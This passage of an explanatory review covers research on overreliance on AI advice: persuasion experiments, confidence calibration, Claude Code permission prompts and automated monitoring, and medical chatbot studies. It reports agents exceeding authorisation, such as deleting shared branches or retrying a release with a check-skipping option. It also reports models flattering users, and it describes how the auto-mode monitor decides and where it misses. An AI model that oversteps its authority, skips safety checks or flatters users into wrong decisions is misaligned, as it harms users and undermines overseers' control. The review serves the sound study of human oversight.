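| 4: person, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 tests the effect of feedback best because the researchers assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people followed the assistant that had always been right far more often than the one that had always been wrong (67% versus 21%). Without feedback, the rates were 38% for the assistant that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong. That difference is well within the range of chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse assistant, but they showed no sign of having learned to distrust it.

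Every switch in that experiment was a mistake, because even the good assistant argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation. Participants had been 95% sure of the right answer on average. Compared with no feedback, feedback reduced the share who followed the bad assistant by 27 percentage points, but it raised the share who followed the good assistant into its first error by 29 points.

Feedback also worked less well when people were unsure of their own answer. In Experiment 1, 61% of these participants followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times, although the group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. About 40% would have switched by chance on questions this uncertain. Because each question had only two options, the best response to an assistant that was always wrong was to pick the option it didn't recommend.

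### Why people need feedback to learn

Jones and colleagues had expected some learning without feedback because earlier experiments had found it. In one, people received numerical advice about when historical events happened. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about the subject. People choosing between two options get no such clue, and a language model can write a fluent argument for either.

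The AI models' false arguments differed somewhat from their true ones, with less mathematics and fewer appeals to scientific principles. The models also conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a right one. On the sourdough question they conceded 54% of the time, since anyone can check the doubling by hand. This sign of a false argument may be disappearing, because GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its false arguments on the same questions.

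Participants noticed some of the errors, even without feedback. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the assistant persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. There was no such difference with hints, so discussion seems to have helped people spot some bad arguments. But people who had resisted the assistant's false claims were no more sceptical of it on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

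Users can learn more about an assistant from a disagreement when they have good reason to be sure of the answer. If a user is 90% sure and her confidence is justified, an assistant that is always wrong is nine times as likely to contradict her as one that is always right (0.9 / 0.1). If she is only 50% sure, both are equally likely to contradict her, so a disagreement doesn't help her tell which kind she is using. People often consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, which is when they learn least from a disagreement.

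The experiments also removed much of this clue for confident participants. The assistant agreed with them in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two, regardless of its accuracy, so the evidence cancelled out for anyone equally sure of all four answers. At work, an assistant that is always wrong would contradict a knowledgeable user most of the time, so that user might become suspicious sooner than the students did.

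Feedback at work is rarely as clear as in the experiment. The effects of bad financial advice may take years to show, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides a chatbot's advice. Asking the chatbot again is a poor substitute for clear feedback. Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's responses and found that participants who overrelied heavily on it sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information.

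### Human advisers, confidence and flattery

In Experiment 4, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer in 83% of conversations and the human adviser's in 65%, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and had to argue against their own first answer about half the time. Even when assigned the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for the AI. One, for example, told a partner that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Such errors may be why a good track record helped the AI but made no clear difference for the human advisers. The results don't show that people would choose a chatbot's advice over a knowledgeable colleague's.

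Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The high rate of persuasion in the first conversation supports the claim that trust starts high. The claim that it is lost rather than gained is less certain, because feedback in Experiment 3 made people more willing to follow a good assistant. In Experiment 4, persuasion also rose from 74% to 90% in one exploratory comparison once the assistant had a helpful record, although there was no significant rise in the planned comparison.

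People were somewhat harder to persuade when they were more confident in their first answer. In a statistical model of the combined data, the AI persuaded 82% of people who were right but only 50% sure, compared with 60% of those who were right and 90% sure. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability made no clear difference. Enjoyment of effortful thinking had a small effect, about four percentage points for a typical difference between people.

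Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. When the AI's opening message complimented the participant, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high, after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. It also can't be essential, since GPT-5 was very persuasive despite flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

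### How far these results apply outside the laboratory

The researchers chose questions that mislead people. Participants got 49% right at first in Experiment 1, no better than guessing, and across the experiments 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Deferring to an assistant is more reasonable on such questions than on questions in a field one knows well. An experienced bookkeeper would probably resist bad advice about a ledger more often.

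The two groups that talked to the AI without feedback in Experiment 3 were also small, with 97 people in total, so the difference between 38% and 48% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The experiment could have missed a modest amount of learning. It is stronger evidence that feedback matters, because the difference between the conditions with and without feedback was large and matched the difference between the first two experiments.

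All the tests without feedback used students at one American university, in a single session of five short conversations. The assistant had instructions to persuade people and permission to lie, whereas ordinary chatbots usually make mistakes without being told to. An honest assistant might express doubt or correct itself when questioned. But its errors would be mixed with many good answers, making a pattern harder to spot than four failures in a row.

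Participants earned nothing for accuracy, so some may not have tried hard. Paying people for accuracy helps, but perhaps only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which people with access to wrong AI advice answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without AI. Payment raised the 9% to 16%, and it raised the share willing to admit they didn't know from 3% to 8%, still far below the 44% among people without AI. People may still behave differently when their job or health is at risk than when they could only miss out on a small payment.

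### What readers infer about a model's confidence

If users rarely learn whether an answer was right, reliable information about the model's uncertainty could partly replace that feedback. Language models have some of this information because they assign probabilities to possible answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of it reaches users. They showed 301 people answers with explanations from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

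Confidence ratings are well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers rated at 70% are correct. The researchers call the difference between the model's calibration and the reader's the "calibration gap". On multiple-choice questions, readers were much too confident in the models. This may be partly because the set had more questions the models were uncertain about than an ordinary set would, so readers who expected the models to do as well as usual would have seemed overconfident.

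A second measure, which doesn't depend on the average level of confidence, is how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75–78%, while readers' ratings scored 59–60%. The probabilities therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the models' text conveyed little of this to readers.

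Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Readers did respond to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which such wording matched the model's actual confidence, both gaps narrowed, but people's answers didn't become more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who knows the subject or can look up the answer.

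Confidence labels that don't match an AI's accuracy can do harm. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a scripted AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labeled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the label was high for right advice and low for wrong advice. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five it was medium.

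Advice with well-calibrated confidence labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with badly calibrated labels raised it by only 2. High confidence made people more likely to accept wrong advice, but the larger effect was underreliance. When the AI's advice was right but labeled low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it. The puzzles differed between the two conditions and came in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

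Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). Calibration made much less difference to the ratings (2.21 versus 2.09). A company that tunes an assistant to please its users could therefore make it sound too sure, and few people would notice. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that only 26% of people who used an overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. The rate of misuse, or inappropriate reliance on the AI, was 41% among people who used the overconfident AI and 28% among those who used a well-calibrated one.

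### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered difficult questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was right about half the time. One group saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. Another saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red, and a third got an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

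The table covers cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow right advice less often. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, these remedies help only when enough of the advice is wrong. Highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 points and increased underreliance by 14, so it would improve decisions only if less than about 56% of the conflicting advice was right (18 / 32). For implied answers, the threshold is about 70%.

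Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and only on the LSAT questions. It made no clear difference when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. In that task, withholding the final figure cut the share of people who moved at all towards useful advice from 91% to 67%, apparently because many didn't bother to do the last calculation.

The disclaimer may not keep working either. Each participant saw advice on only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed research on such remedies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Jones and colleagues had also warned their participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

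Another common suggestion is to have people answer before they see the advice. Bo and colleagues consider this a remedy in itself, because it makes people think about the problem first. But everyone in their experiment answered first, as did everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Fregosi and colleagues. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much answering first helps, only that plenty of overreliance remains when people do it.

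Remedies that make an answer easier to check have better support. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Describing where a system tends to fail also helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, though the evidence is still limited.

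Organisations could also create the feedback that daily work lacks. An accounting firm, for example, could run an assistant on last year's closed cases and show staff which answers were wrong. A high overall score might make them less careful, as a good record did in Experiment 3. Results for each type of task would be more useful, because staff could then check the assistant's work most closely where it had failed before.

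## Whether people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it

A permission prompt gives the user a chance to stop an agent's mistake before it takes effect. The agent shows the proposed command and waits for the user to approve or reject it. In Claude Code's manual mode, this happens before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

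In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave examples of actions that someone ought to catch, adapted from the company's internal incident log. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches", tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on her own computer. Another, told to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. A third failed a safety check while releasing software and tried again with an option that skips the check.

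A user can stop any of these actions if she reads the approval prompt and understands what the command will do. But she may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, almost all of them harmless. Approval fatigue is the resulting loss of attention, in which people keep clicking "approve" without looking closely.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work with an agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

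Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that can replace the prompts. In auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to make a bad decision. A quick first pass clears most commands, and the model reasons at more length about the rest. If it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

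The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89.0%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, so adding human review raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one misses, but the testers stopped only 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, not six.

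The combined figure was calculated, not measured, because no tester worked alongside the automated check. People might have been even less attentive if they knew that software was also reviewing each command, or more attentive if it left them only a few doubtful cases.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The rate at which the check stopped them stayed flat. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue and Bainbridge's much older observation that people are bad at watching for rare faults. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

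Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may have picked up the habit of approving in earlier work, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a test project.

### What a 97% approval rate reveals

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The figure in its March article was 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

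We would expect careful users to have a high approval rate too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. Users also reject some harmless commands, for example because they would rather do the step themselves. The next table compares two hypothetical users, one who catches every dangerous command and one who catches them about as often as Anthropic's testers did.

| | Dangerous commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | Approval rate |
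|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 100 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 97% |
| Inattentive user | 14 of 100 | 287 of 9,900 | 97% |

The two users have the same approval rate, but the second lets 86 dangerous commands through. Nobody has published the real share of dangerous prompts, and 1% may be too high. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents that other developers had built on Anthropic's models were irreversible. Many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are what the user wants. If only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

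Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of these users may have been working on isolated machines where an agent could do little damage, but many evidently decided the prompts weren't worth answering.

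Developers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another said that reviewing every request defeats the point of being faster.

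In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people did this reliably, far more than 13.6% of Anthropic's testers should have noticed a plainly dangerous command. Differences between the two groups may partly explain the gap, but people also tend to overestimate how careful they are, and a survey can't correct for that. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from habit or a deadline.

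### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because a user can reject a safe plan if she prefers another design, while she may have no opinion about a command that lists a folder's contents.

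A plan is also easier to judge because it explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of the changed file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

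People catch more when the prompt describes an action's consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

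That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, even though Yan's participants had nothing at stake either. Plain language is one possible reason. Another is that more than a third of the prompts were for unwanted actions, which gave participants reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Only 21% of Yan's participants allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm the flight. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome a call she hadn't asked for.

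Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would make people more careful. In a second group, an automated reviewer approved eight of the necessary actions and asked the participant about the remaining ten actions, including all seven oversteps. These participants blocked 53.9% of the oversteps, no better than people who saw all 18 prompts. A session of 18 prompts may be too short to cause much fatigue, but the result is a reason to doubt that reducing the number of prompts is enough by itself.

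People in a third group set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the overreach. Choosing to decide each case themselves didn't guarantee that they would be strict. The comparison with the other two groups is weaker because Yan recruited part of this group separately.

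### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic published its study of autonomy in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

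Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise an agent as they get to know it. A new user approves each step, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the data as showing that oversight changes form but doesn't disappear. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end.

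The same numbers are compatible with growing complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Interruptions would probably also rise if people merely switched the prompts off, because anyone who can't reject a command at the prompt has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

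Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing whether people interrupt the turns in which the agent is going wrong, which the study doesn't measure. The study also can't separate learning from selection, because people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Monitoring an agent makes sense when its mistakes are easy to undo. A developer can let it make ten small errors in a code draft and fix them together, since nothing depends on the draft yet. Monitoring is much less suitable for a command like the one that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before release, and that the shift to monitoring may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

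The amount of work that agents produce also limits how much people can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Supervisors who do engage with the work may still not judge it independently. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), agents were randomly set to favour one option, and the 50 professional analysts using them chose that option 86% of the time.

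### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

Anthropic published the tester study to explain a change in its product. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those subscriptions. Its current documentation lists auto mode as the default for new versions of Claude Code in the terminal and in a popular code editor, on any subscription. People who never open the settings will therefore seldom see the prompts that the testers failed to read.

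The company has a commercial interest in this change, since agents that don't stop for approval get more done. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were or how closely they matched what the check is built to block. The article also doesn't give the number of harmless commands the check would have stopped in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In Anthropic's March tests, an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, which suggests that the check wasn't blocking everything.

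The testers also had no stake in the code. A developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete her own company's database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and developers at work have deadlines. The true rate for ordinary users could be well above or below 13.6%. To match the check on plainly dangerous commands, though, ordinary users would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did.

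Anthropic also examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm, comparable to deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. And because the rates cover only flagged sessions, the comparison could mislead if the systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

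The check is much weaker when an action's danger depends only on what the user meant. In March, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

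Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested a newer version of Claude Code's permission check on software operations tasks with vague limits. The check allowed 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the task and blocked 19 of 52 that were within it. Most of the forbidden actions broke a rule that the request hadn't mentioned, such as whose files the agent could delete. When the researchers ran the check again on the same actions, it allowed 16 of the 24 forbidden actions with the original requests and two when the requests stated the limits. Stating the limits also reduced the share of legitimate actions it blocked from 42% to 2%.

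Someone who wrote a vague request has an advantage in reviewing the resulting action because she knows whose files she meant. Anthropic's testers had no such advantage because the danger lay in the command itself, so their poor result doesn't establish that people do as badly at spotting actions they didn't intend. The requester would still have to read the approval prompt, and the prompt would have to show who owns the files.

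Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% catch rate because the experiment measured routine clicking, and the March article had already distinguished auto mode from careful human review. Claude Code also lets users choose actions that will always trigger a prompt, even in auto mode. A company could keep prompts for deleting live data and leave the rest to auto mode's check. Its staff would then see few enough prompts to think about each one, although Yan's participants approved most of the overreach that they had specifically asked to decide on themselves.

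## Patients and doctors who use chatbots for medical decisions

A patient who asks a chatbot a health question carries out the advice herself, so no permission prompt appears before she acts. She decides whether to wait, see a doctor or call an ambulance, often without being able to judge the answer. A doctor who consults the same chatbot can compare its answer with her training and her examination of the patient.

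OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). DHInsights reports that about one in three people said they used AI for health advice in a poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation. Yarza Navarro-Schär writes in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an article from MIT's AgeLab on trust in medical AI, that barriers to seeing a doctor give people another reason to use chatbots. She expects this to matter most for older people, who tend to have more health questions. It is unclear how many people turn to chatbots mainly because of cost or waiting times.

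### Where conversations with patients broke down

Patients can come away from a chatbot no better informed even when it is able to give the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in February 2026, asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

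Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group gave 600 responses.

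The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models wrote in conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
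| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of listing a relevant condition. For example, if 33% of chatbot users listed one, about 46% of the control group would.

On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but this fell to 69% when a participant had to describe the symptoms. Participants named a relevant condition in less than 35% of their final answers, so the larger drop came between the models' replies and the participants' answers.

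Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Models also misread messages, for example by focusing on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that wasn't central to the case. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One model response advised lying down in a dark room, while the other correctly advised emergency care.

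Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The participants weren't ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. A real patient can feel her symptoms and may describe them better, but she may also be frightened or in pain. The models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Newer models probably have more medical knowledge, but these models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given all the facts. Participants would have benefited more from questions about missing symptoms and from answers that made the most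 important suggestion hard to overlook.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with people using current models. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for human participants. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

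### Compared with no advice at all

The Oxford control group could search the internet, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than nothing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closer to that comparison in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs of moles and asked which were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A specialised image program gave advice that was right on ten of the 12. For some participants, a language model, GPT-4V, also wrote an explanation of the program's verdict.

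Participants' accuracy was 69.7% without AI advice and 75.8% with it, but they would have scored 83.3% by always following the advice. The size of the benefit depended on how often the advice was right and how persuasively the program presented it.

| Form of the advice | Effect of right advice | Effect of wrong advice | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
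| With an explanation by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

With the written explanations, advice improves accuracy on average only if it is right more than about 61% of the time (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1)). Without an explanation, the threshold is almost the same, at 63%. The explanations mainly made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. This helped overall in this case because the program was right 83% of the time.

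Most of the gain came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed harmless moles, so an overall gain of 6 points means that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point. The AI therefore prevented many false alarms but hardly reduced missed cancers, the more dangerous error.

The value of a chatbot also depends on what the patient would otherwise do. In the Oxford trial, chatbots were no better than an internet search at helping people choose a course of action. Someone with no other source of information might benefit, as Xu and colleagues' participants did, if the tool is accurate enough. But a patient who would have gone to a doctor can end up much worse off if she stays at home because of the chatbot's advice.

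### A lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026 over medical advice from ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. A Reuters report carried by ARY News describes his main allegations. Winters had recurrent dizzy spells in 2025, and he alleges that GPT-4o advised him to limit his movement and stay at home. He also alleges that when he asked about tenderness in his groin, it answered that this was probably nothing dangerous.

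The next day he went to hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to the lawsuit, his doctors said his lack of movement had probably caused it. The lawsuit also claims that the chatbot at first advised him to see a medical professional but later stopped, and that it urged him to avoid rehabilitation after his hospital stay.

These are one side's claims. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT isn't a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that blaming chatbots for the whole outcome oversimplifies people's medical decisions. The company had acknowledged that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model too agreeable and flattering, and it withdrew the update. This makes the account more plausible but doesn't prove that flattery affected Winters' treatment.

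The chat logs and medical records can show what GPT-4o wrote and when Winters fell ill. It will be harder to show that he would have gone to a doctor without the chatbot and that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism. Yarza Navarro-Schär writes that, according to the lawsuit, people around Winters had urged him to go to hospital. If so, he had better advice, and the chatbot's answers conflicted with it.

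### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice also affects doctors' decisions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

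Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The second group's overall score understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because three of its six cases came with good advice. If the doctors did as well as the first group on those three, they scored only about 62% on the others (2 × 73.3 − 84.9).

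The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The planted errors were also far more frequent than one would hope for in practice. The trial measured how doctors respond to errors, not how often GPT-4o causes a misdiagnosis.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 doctors who had also received AI training. They again put errors into three of six recommendations. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of each recommendation's accuracy. That group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light depends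 on other models detecting the error, so it would help less with mistakes that the models share.

Citations are another possible safeguard, because they let a doctor check the evidence behind an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system running on Llama-4 Scout that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. They also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer.

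Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table uses Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, which count only cases where the advice could make a difference.

| | At least one source seemed to support the advice | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

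Relying on supported answers was sensible on average. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support in the sources, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when a wrong answer seemed well supported, doctors usually gave up their own right one, though there were few such cases. The sources may not have caused all of the difference, because doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

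### Whether experience protects doctors

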